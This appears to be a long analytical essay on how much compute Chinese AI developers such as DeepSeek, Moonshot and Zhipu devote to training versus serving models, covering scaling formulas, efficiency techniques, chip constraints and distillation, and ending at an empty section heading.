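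Kaplan's data also show why a rich developer might train a model much smaller than the largest it could. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic got those gains from later training, without a larger pretrained model. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, but scored 12 points lower on the index. However, Anthropic did not test all these models under the same conditions.

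### What it takes to serve Kimi K3

Experiments account for most of the research compute that developers don't spend on final training runs. Serving customers uses additional chips outside the research budget, and it also affects which models are worth training.

Serving a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so serving catches up with pretraining once a model has handled three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's technical report. Suppose it handles a trillion tokens a day, which is a round number and not a published one:

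2 × 104.2 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day

If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, then after 99 days it would have used more compute serving the model than pretraining it. The range of token counts assumed earlier for K3 gives 47 to 150 days, and most models stay on sale for longer than that.

Equal amounts of arithmetic do not need equal numbers of chips, because serving makes poorer use of them. In training, a chip processes long stretches of text at once. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch parameters from memory at every step, so the chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of this kind of work. (Their appendix gives a lower range still.)

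| Work | Utilisation | B300-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining K3 on 33 trillion tokens in 90 days | 30% | 1,800 |
| Serving K3, a trillion tokens a day | 30% | 1,600 |
| Serving K3, a trillion tokens a day | 10% | 4,800 |
| The same, with enough chips for a peak of twice the average | 10% | 9,600 |

Moonshot might need five times as many chips to serve K3 as to pretrain it. This estimate could be too high, because models often process the same text repeatedly. A coding assistant may process the same files dozens of times in an afternoon, and K3 can reuse stored results instead of recomputing them. If a company includes these reused tokens in its daily total, it overstates the work its chips do.

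Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that the largest current models have 800 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's estimated 35,000 B300-equivalents could pretrain a model of that size on as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on in about 16 days. Serving a trillion tokens a day with that model at 10% utilisation would take about 37,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than DeepSeek has. DeepSeek could therefore train the model but offer it to only a fraction of its customers, which may be a large part of what Liang meant when he said that DeepSeek could not afford such a model.

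A developer can partly get around this. It can charge a high price for the large model to keep demand low, or use the large model mainly to teach a smaller one and sell that. The second option takes compute for both training runs and for producing the teaching material with the large model. The developer can also publish the weights and let other companies serve the model on their own chips. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks a shortage of chips for serving is part of the reason Chinese developers publish their weights, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to…*. Ball considers it a minor reason, and he has a conflict of interest because OpenAI competes with these developers, but the arithmetic makes the idea plausible.

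### Smaller models trained on more text

A company that expects heavy use can reduce the compute it needs for serving by making its model smaller and training it for longer. DeepMind built a model called Chinchilla in 2022 to test its rule for dividing a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and data. The rule left out the compute needed for serving. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2023) added it and concluded that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than DeepMind's rule recommends.

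DeepMind's fitted formula shows how the trade works. It predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is error that no amount of training removes. The other two shrink as the model grows and as it sees more text, so a developer can make up for a smaller N with a larger D. Starting from the cheapest way to reach a given loss in training, the formula gives these results:

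| Model size | Tokens needed for the same loss | Pretraining compute | Cost of serving a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 × | 1 × | 1 × |
| Half | 2.4 × | 1.2 × | 0.5 × |
| A quarter | 11.5 × | 2.9 × | 0.25 × |

Halving the model's size adds about a fifth to pretraining compute and halves the compute needed to serve it. The company recovers the extra training compute once it has served about 1.25 times as many tokens as it would have used to train the full-sized model. If the full-sized model would have needed 30 trillion training tokens and the company serves a trillion tokens a day, this takes a little over five weeks. If the company halves the model again, it recovers the extra compute only after serving about 20 times the original number of training tokens. That would take more than a year and a half at the same rate, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

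DeepMind fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token, so the exact numbers will not hold for mixture-of-experts models. But Chinese developers train their models on a lot of text for their size. DeepSeek used about 670 tokens per active parameter for V4-Pro and nearly 2,500 for V4-Flash, the cheaper version, compared with about 20 under DeepMind's rule. The best ratio is higher for a mixture-of-experts model, but probably not a hundred times higher, so DeepSeek seems to have designed V4-Flash to be cheap to serve.

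The need to serve customers leads developers to train smaller models, but training a smaller model to the same quality takes slightly more compute. The training run shrinks only if the company settles for a weaker model or gives up chips it would otherwise have used for training. Forecasters who see few active parameters in Chinese models should therefore check the token counts before concluding that the runs are small.

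### Why very large models need tightly linked chips

Chip totals also don't show how the chips are connected. A model has to keep all its parameters in fast memory while it runs, including the experts that a given token does not use. At half a byte each, which is about as far as developers compress them, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A standard Nvidia server with eight B200 chips has about that much memory, and the model needs more for each user's conversation. SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, says K3 does not fit on one of these servers. It does fit on eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, or on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 chips so that they work almost like a single chip.

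A developer with older chips can spread the model over several servers, but moving data between them causes delays. K3 has 93 layers, and in nearly all of them each token has to reach 16 experts, which may be on different chips, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. To write 50 tokens a second for one user, the system must finish each layer in about a fifth of a millisecond, including the exchange of data. Links inside a server or a linked cabinet are fast enough for this, but ordinary network cables between servers are many times slower.

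Moonshot designed K3 around this problem. K3 halves the traffic by compressing each token's data from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. Moonshot's software also moves experts between chips so that one busy expert does not hold up all the others. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes communication between chips as one of the main limits on how many experts a model can have.

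Chinese developers can't legally buy the NVL72. Many of them own H800s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so K3's parameters alone would fill 18 of them, spread over three servers. H200s have 141 gigabytes each, so the parameters would take two servers. Huawei builds its own linked systems, including one that connects 384 Ascend chips, but it is unclear how many it can make. Renting abroad has been the easiest way for Chinese companies to use the newest linked systems, but the American rule of November 2026 has put that in doubt.

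Slow links between chips hinder training less than serving, because training can process many texts at once and do some of the arithmetic while data is in transit. DeepSeek trained V3 on servers of eight H800s, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic. The shortage of linked chips therefore limits the total size of the models that Chinese developers can serve at a reasonable speed. It does not directly limit training compute, which depends on active parameters and tokens. But a developer that can't serve a bigger model can use more training compute only by adding more text or more reinforcement learning, and the formula above shows how quickly the returns from text alone fall. With less to gain from a very large run, the developer is more likely to use the chips for something else.

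Moonshot's Kimi K3 is evidence that the limit on model size can rise. Kimi K2 had just over a trillion parameters and would fit on one server of eight H200s at one byte per parameter. A year later Moonshot released K3, which is nearly three times as large, although the company had trouble serving it.

### Moonshot's shortage

Moonshot released K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped selling new subscriptions on July 19. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) quotes a company statement that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen sales in batches as it added chips. Shen also reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

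Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge*, quote a stronger commitment from Moonshot's notice: "All available computing resources will be dedicated to serving existing subscribers." The notice was an apology to customers, and "available" may have meant only the chips already set aside for serving, so Moonshot may not have stopped its experiments, as a literal reading would suggest. 杨 (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, reproduces the full Chinese notice, in which Moonshot adds that new subscribers would have to buy the coding tool separately from the chatbot so that it could match its chips to demand more precisely.

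Moonshot's shortage was real, but it came in the first days after a popular release, when demand is least typical. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge, but that the main problem was probably that it had failed to predict how popular K3 would be. In AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Su also called K3 "very demanding" to run. The shortage cannot have made K3 smaller, because Moonshot had already trained it. Moonshot later found enough compute for the additional post-training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

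The decision to turn customers away is also ambiguous. Moonshot could have kept selling subscriptions for longer if it had been willing to take any number of chips from its researchers. By refusing new customers, it limited how much compute serving could take. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview, reports a similar policy at Anthropic. According to the summary, finance chief Krishna Rao said that there is a level of compute for developing models that Anthropic "will not go below", even if this makes customers harder to serve. The companies differ in how much compute they have above that minimum, and one with a million chips can protect its research and still serve most of the people who want to pay.

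The more direct evidence of crowding out in China comes from Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, who said in January 2026 that delivering current work took up most of the compute. His claim is stronger than what Moonshot's notice supports, because it describes normal conditions rather than a surge, but it is also harder to check. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so "delivery" could include chips that it rents to other companies and never planned to use for Qwen. Alibaba has also continued to build large models, and it previewed Qwen3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion total parameters, on the weekend of Moonshot's announcement. Without the model's active parameter and token counts, outsiders can't tell whether the training run was also large.

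Together, these statements make it likely that serving customers takes chips away from research at Chinese companies, particularly after a successful release, but they do not show how many chips.

### Whether customers pay for the next run

Serving customers also earns money that companies can spend on chips. A developer that keeps a large share of its chips for customers this year may be able to afford a larger training run next year than one that used all its chips for training.

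In the United States, developers have added compute as their revenue has grown. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company then agreed to use more of Amazon's and Google's chips, and to rent an entire xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents for up to $15 billion a year. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's total computing power also grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025.

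The share of its compute that a developer can use for research without investors' money depends on how much it earns above its costs. Suppose a company rents chips at $2 an hour. If it sells an hour of serving for $4, that hour pays for itself and for an hour of research, so research can take half of the company's chips. If competition pushes the price down to $2.50, it takes four hours of serving to pay for one hour of research, and research gets a fifth. Chinese developers mostly earn far less from their models than American ones do, and anyone may serve an open-weight model, subject to its licence, which makes high prices hard to keep. K3 may be an exception. On one set of tests that The Decoder cites, it cost users an average of $0.94 a task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

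Revenue from customers helps pay for later training runs only if developers can also get chips with it. Anthropic can turn revenue into computing power about as fast as its suppliers can build data centres. The chips available to Chinese companies are fewer, slower or abroad. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said after K3's release that Chinese companies could easily rent chips outside China, and Moonshot evidently expected to find more capacity quickly. This suggests that the argument that customers pay for later runs applied fairly well to Chinese companies in the summer of 2026. It is weaker now. If American cloud companies and others that use American chips can't get licences to serve large Chinese customers, extra revenue will mostly bid up the price of the remaining chips.

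A developer that spends new revenue on chips won't necessarily make its final run proportionally larger. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of almost any company its size, but most of the models it released in 2026 still took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It used the new capacity mainly for customers, experiments and other training. A Chinese developer whose sales grew quickly would probably have a higher compute ceiling a year later, but it would also have more customers to serve, and there is no evidence from American developers that it would put a larger share of its chips into one model.

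## Whether efficient training leads to smaller runs

Chinese developers have worked hard to get more out of each chip, but they will not necessarily train with less compute as a result. If a new method doubles the efficiency of training, a developer can train the same model with half the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one.

Forecasters often put the two effects together by counting effective compute, which adjusts training compute for the quality of the methods:

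effective compute = efficiency × training compute

A developer needs a certain amount of effective compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles in a year and the developer only wants to match last year's capability, its training run halves in size. If competitors force it to aim for four times as much effective compute, the run doubles despite the efficiency gain.

Developers with better methods also still have most of their original reason to do large runs. DeepMind's formula, introduced above, implies that doubling training compute removes about 10% of the avoidable part of a model's loss, provided the developer divides the compute well between parameters and data. Doubling compute removes the same percentage after an efficiency gain, though the improvement is smaller in absolute terms because less avoidable loss remains.

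### What the main techniques save

Mixture-of-experts layers save the most compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or 3%, because each layer sends a token to only six of its 384 experts, plus one expert that processes every token. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic in both training and serving, but not the memory the model needs.

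Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, so long documents and long chains of reasoning take much more compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sparse attention, in which a small component that uses little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then fully compares each token with only the 2,048 that score highest. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in sixty. V4 also compresses the text. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and read all the entries. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needed, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

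That 27% is for a model working at the end of a very long text, so it doesn't apply to the training run. DeepSeek began V4's pretraining with ordinary attention on passages of about 4,000 tokens. It switched to sparse attention when the passages reached 64,000 tokens and kept it for the rest of training. So sparse attention saved some compute in pretraining, but much less than it saves in serving.

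Low-precision arithmetic speeds up operations but doesn't reduce their number. A chip performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same run takes fewer chip-hours. This raises the compute ceiling, which gives a forecaster who counts in FLOP a reason to expect larger runs. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers brings less for now. V4 saves memory by storing its experts as 4-bit numbers, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

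Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. Most developers have used an optimizer called Adam since 2014, which scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the adjustment, so that a few strong patterns in the data don't outweigh everything else. The model then needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, explained at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 that Muon became unstable at the size of Kimi K2 and that the company had to modify it. *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲* (Li, 2026) reports that Yang presented such gains as a way to keep raising the limit of model intelligence, rather than as a way to make training runs smaller.

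| Technique | In training | In serving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Fewer operations per token | Fewer operations per token |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Fewer operations on long texts | Fewer operations and much less memory on long texts |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Same number of operations, done faster | Faster, with less memory |
| Muon | Fewer tokens for the same loss | No effect |

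Much of DeepSeek's recent work has gone into serving models to users. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token to process input and 16 billion to generate output. To avoid reprocessing a long text at every step, a model stores intermediate results in the chip's fast memory. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for the main part of this stored data, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, so that part takes up less than a gigabyte for a million tokens.

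More efficient serving could make training runs larger rather than smaller, because it frees chips for training. But a developer can also cut its prices and attract more customers, who use up those chips. DeepSeek has at least set a low price. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek V4 is a good-enough model for almost nothing*, V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and savings in serving explain the low price.

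Some of these techniques may also reduce capability. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse attention limits what a model can do, and points out that open-weight models began falling further behind closed ones around the time they adopted it. If this is right, developers will have to use some of the compute they saved to make up the loss. But the timing is weak evidence, because the closed developers were also adding compute faster. When DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, it found no substantial loss of performance, and the new version scored four points higher on an outside test of long texts.

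### DeepSeek's models from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek has used its efficiency gains in both ways, sometimes in the same release. It tested the pretrained versions of V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro on the same 24 benchmarks, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

| Older model | Newer model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | V4-Flash | 3.5 × 10^24 → 2.5 × 10^24 | Newer model better on 17 of 24 tests |
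| V3.2 | V4-Pro | 3.5 × 10^24 → 9.7 × 10^24 | Newer model better on 21 of 24 tests |
| V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | 9.7 × 10^24 → 4.3 × 10^24 | About equal, according to DeepSeek |
| V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 → 4.3 × 10^24 | Newer model better overall |

(The figure for V3.2 is V3's pretraining plus the 944 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to adapt the model to sparse attention. The figure for V4.1-Flash assumes 16 billion active parameters for each of its 45 trillion training tokens.)

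V4-Flash shows that DeepSeek could have matched V3.2 with a smaller run. It took about 30% less compute than V3.2 and did better on most tests, though worse on some coding and mathematics. V4.1-Flash is a stronger example. DeepSeek trained it five months after V4-Pro, to about the same standard, with less than half the compute. Better data and better architecture both contributed to this reduction.

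So a Chinese developer sometimes trains a smaller model because its methods have improved. But besides V4-Flash, DeepSeek also trained V4-Pro, with almost three times V3.2's compute, and got a much better model. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, V3.2 scored 28, V4-Flash 30 and V4-Pro 55. DeepSeek calls V4.1-Flash a "new starting point for our continued scaling efforts", and trained it with 1.7 times as much compute as the previous Flash model.

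Forecasters need the growth of the largest run. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro 16 months later:

(9.7 × 10^24 ÷ 3.3 × 10^24)^(12/16) ≈ 2.2 times a year

DeepSeek's training methods became much more efficient over those 16 months, but the compute used in its largest run still tripled. DeepSeek therefore put the compute it saved back into training and added more.

DeepSeek's training compute grew more slowly than the frontier's. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek's would have grown 8.5-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro used about a third of that. The comparison may be a little unfair to DeepSeek, because outsiders have tended to overestimate American runs, as Anthropic's disclosures show. It also leaves out post-training, which was negligible for V3. If V4-Pro's post-training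 took as much compute as its pretraining, DeepSeek's total grew about 3.8-fold a year, which is still below the trend.

A growth rate from two models is unreliable, especially since DeepSeek's runs have not grown smoothly. The Decoder points out that R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all used V3's design. Anyone measuring the growth of DeepSeek's pretraining in December 2025, four months before V4-Pro's release, would have found almost none and might have concluded that the company no longer wanted larger runs.

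Meanwhile, DeepSeek was using more compute for post-training, though not for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists insufficient post-training compute as one reason open models were falling behind, and says the new model's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Based on V3's pretraining, that is at least 266,000 chip-hours, compared with 5,000 for V3's post-training. Sparse attention, which also reduces the compute needed for serving, helped make this increase practical because a model that practises long tasks writes and rereads a lot of text.

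### Liang on chips and money

In a 2024 interview, Liang said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. (The Institute for Progress, or IFP, quotes the remark in its case for tighter export controls.) In March 2025, The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) cited a person close to the company who said that it was in no rush to raise funds and that Liang wanted to improve its models with minimal resources. The same person called it a key problem that "the scaling law still exists", meaning that models still get better with more compute, so Liang's wish to use minimal resources may not mean that he prefers small runs.

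By 2026 DeepSeek also wanted money. The Information reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the company and prompted its first outside funding round. DeepSeek probably would not have given up its independence from investors to pay for more compute if efficient methods had made large amounts of it unnecessary.

Liang's most detailed remarks come from the unconfirmed notes of his May 2026 meeting with investors. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This makes it more likely that the notes describe real comments, but it does not confirm any particular line.

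In the notes, Liang attributes Chinese companies' efficiency to scarcity. In The Low Down's translation, he says American developers are worse at controlling costs because they don't have to. According to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), he also hoped to spend the new money within six months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reads the notes as a plan to put the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources into finding the upper limits of machine intelligence. Liang was asking for money at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise what more money would buy.

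One of Liang's answers is some evidence against smaller runs. Asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training, he reportedly said that it would, but that neither money nor chips limited how fast that work could go. DeepSeek needed high-quality examples written or checked by experts, which take time to collect. In another answer he said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much of this work as American companies, which doesn't fit very well with his claim that money wasn't the limit. If expert data was the bottleneck in May, extra chips would have done little for that part of post-training at first, and DeepSeek would have had more reason to use them for pretraining.

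Liang's statements describe a company that would train larger models if it could. The 2024 interview and the funding round support this even without the leaked notes.

### Zhipu keeps its base model

The best case for efficiency as a lasting preference comes from Zhipu. On August 14, 2026, it released GLM-5.3, which has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2. Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu applied the recipe from GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied set of simulated workplaces, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

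In Zhipu's own testing, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, up from 46.2 and just below Kimi K3's 67.5. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work run by the outside company Artificial Analysis, it scored 1,769, up from 1,508 and ahead of K3's 1,682. K3 is a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters to GLM-5.3's roughly 750 billion. If Zhipu can overtake it on useful work without a new pretraining run, the company has less reason to pay for one.

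Zhipu's customers give it another reason to keep the model small. According to Huxiu, Zhipu still gets an important part of its revenue from government bodies and companies that run models on their own machines, and a larger model would need more hardware and more work to adapt it to Chinese chips. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H200s, while K3 needs two such servers even at half a byte per parameter. More chips for Zhipu would not change this, because the limit is its customers' hardware. Huxiu also reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, prefers to find the one variable most worth scaling next instead of scaling everything at once.

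Customers may not want larger models. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of Larridin, which measures how companies use AI, says that Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. A developer whose customers mostly do ordinary work might earn little extra from a model that is better at the hardest 25% of tasks.

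This preference about model size is real and could outlast the chip shortage, but a developer can increase training compute without making the model bigger. Zhipu did this with GLM-5.3, which got much more post-training than GLM-5.2 on the same base model.

GLM-5.3 is also less persuasive as evidence because Zhipu had enlarged its base model only six months earlier. Capital City Rock's *GLM-5 launch signals a new era in AI* reports that GLM-5 has 744 billion total parameters, up from its predecessor's 355 billion, and 40 billion active ones, up from 32 billion, and that it was pretrained on 28.5 trillion tokens. (*GLM-5* (2026) gives 27 trillion for the first stage.) With 28.5 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70% of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek went 16 months between new base models and improved the old one in the meantime, and Zhipu may be doing the same. Huxiu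 reports that Zhipu is building a gigawatt-scale data centre, which would be far more than it needs for the models it has trained so far.

### Where the compute goes in post-training

Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a bet that intensive post-training can improve a model without a larger base model. This approach might save compute or only shift its use to post-training.

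In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on the attempt takes about six more. Pretraining takes only about six in total. Reinforcement learning therefore uses as much compute as pretraining once the model has trained on three-quarters as many tokens. For GLM-5 that would be about 21 trillion tokens, or more than 200 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Zhipu has not published how many tokens it used, but the number is probably well below this.

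Chip time rises faster than the arithmetic. Suppose that writing runs at 10% utilisation and learning at 30%:

- pretraining: 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 units of chip time per token
- practice: 2 ÷ 0.1 + 6 ÷ 0.3 = 40 units of chip time per token

A token of reinforcement learning takes only a third more arithmetic than a token of pretraining, but twice the chip time. A developer that moves half its training chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning will therefore report a smaller run in FLOP, even though it uses as many chips as before. A forecaster who divides that run's FLOP by the compute ceiling will think the developer is choosing to use less of its available compute.

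Reinforcement learning also suits the chips that Chinese developers have. Machines can generate attempts separately and submit them as they finish, so developers can spread this work across sites that would be too slow to share a pretraining run. They can also use Huawei's Ascend chips for it, at least in principle. DeepSeek tested the software that moves data between V4's experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and the largest speed-ups came in work like generating these attempts. For a company with many small sites, adding post-training may be easier than doubling a pretraining run, and it could bring the total compute behind a released model closer to the ceiling.

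Post-training can replace pretraining to a large extent on reasoning. V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro when it reasons for longer, but it remains behind on factual knowledge and the most complex tasks. DeepSeek attributes the knowledge gap to V4-Flash's smaller size. V4.1-Flash did better on knowledge but still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need an expert's background. A developer that cares mostly about everyday coding can put off a larger pretraining run for a while, but one that wants to compete on all kinds of tasks will probably need it sooner.

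Zhipu's next base model will be a better test than GLM-5.3. If Zhipu's new data centre opens and the company still pretrains a model with about 40 billion active parameters on about 30 trillion tokens, it prefers a smaller pretraining run than its compute allows. Even then, its total training compute could keep growing.

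## What a developer saves by following the frontier

Chinese developers can also save compute by following the leaders. A company willing to reach a capability some months later can use methods that have become more efficient in the meantime, copy discoveries that took the leaders many experiments, and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. These savings could account for much of the difference in size between Chinese and American training runs, but they only help a company reach a capability that another developer already has.

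### Cheaper methods and copied discoveries

The compute needed for a given capability falls every year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months.

Language models have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability, then related capability to training compute:

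capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods, including the data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but were trained with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate is very uncertain. Calculating it from each Llama family separately gives figures from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

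A follower gets this saving only if it knows the newer methods. If a Chinese developer were seven months behind in its methods as well as its models, waiting seven months would save it nothing. Chinese developers invent some methods themselves and learn others from papers, gossip and people who change jobs.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether all this is enough for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. A method that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so the poorer developer has to gain more to narrow it. The essay casts doubt on whether poorer developers can out-invent richer ones, because testing new methods takes compute and some of the best methods save more in larger runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does.

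Copying can be quick. A small academic team built a rival to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing little more than its general design. The team used about half as much compute, but its program scored 80 on a standard test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing the first one, o1, in September 2024. But the leaders copy too. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach in about two weeks, and anyone, including the leaders, can study an open-weight model.

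Copying saves a developer more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, other companies could skip many experiments that would have failed, but each still had to train its own model. A developer could use the chips this frees for a larger final run. The saving on experiments has been limited so far, since MiniMax and Zhipu still used most of their research compute for work other than final runs.

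### How much distillation saves

Distillation gives followers an advantage that the leaders mostly lack, because nobody has a stronger model for the leaders to learn from. Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Companies that distil a competitor's model usually have only the text of its answers.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is the best-known example of catching up with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against perhaps 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little compute in post-training. R1 was also somewhat weaker, scoring about three points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Even if the tenfold difference is right, it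 includes the effects of more efficient methods, copying and DeepSeek's own inventions, so it doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

DeepSeek ran a cleaner test when it used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition; MATH, a set of easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

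| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much distillation appears to save depends on the test. The smallest model distilled from R1 has about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, and it keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but by only several times on GPQA. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a general model.

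Distillation itself takes very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Generating them took R1 at least 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student model on them took about 8 × 10^20. Together that is about 0.03% of the compute used to train R1. But Alibaba had already pretrained the student, and pretraining a model of that size on just one trillion tokens takes 250 times as much compute as training it on DeepSeek's examples. The examples replaced compute-intensive post-training but not pretraining, which still accounts for the largest part of the total compute for most Chinese models.

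There is less evidence on broad capability. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation alone reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, though, GPT-5 mini scores 144 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six-point gap equals about five months of progress.

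Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than on other tasks, and they are often poor at recalling facts. They usually also need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. A threefold saving in compute is a reasonable assumption, though nobody has measured the saving for a frontier model.

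### How far behind Chinese models are

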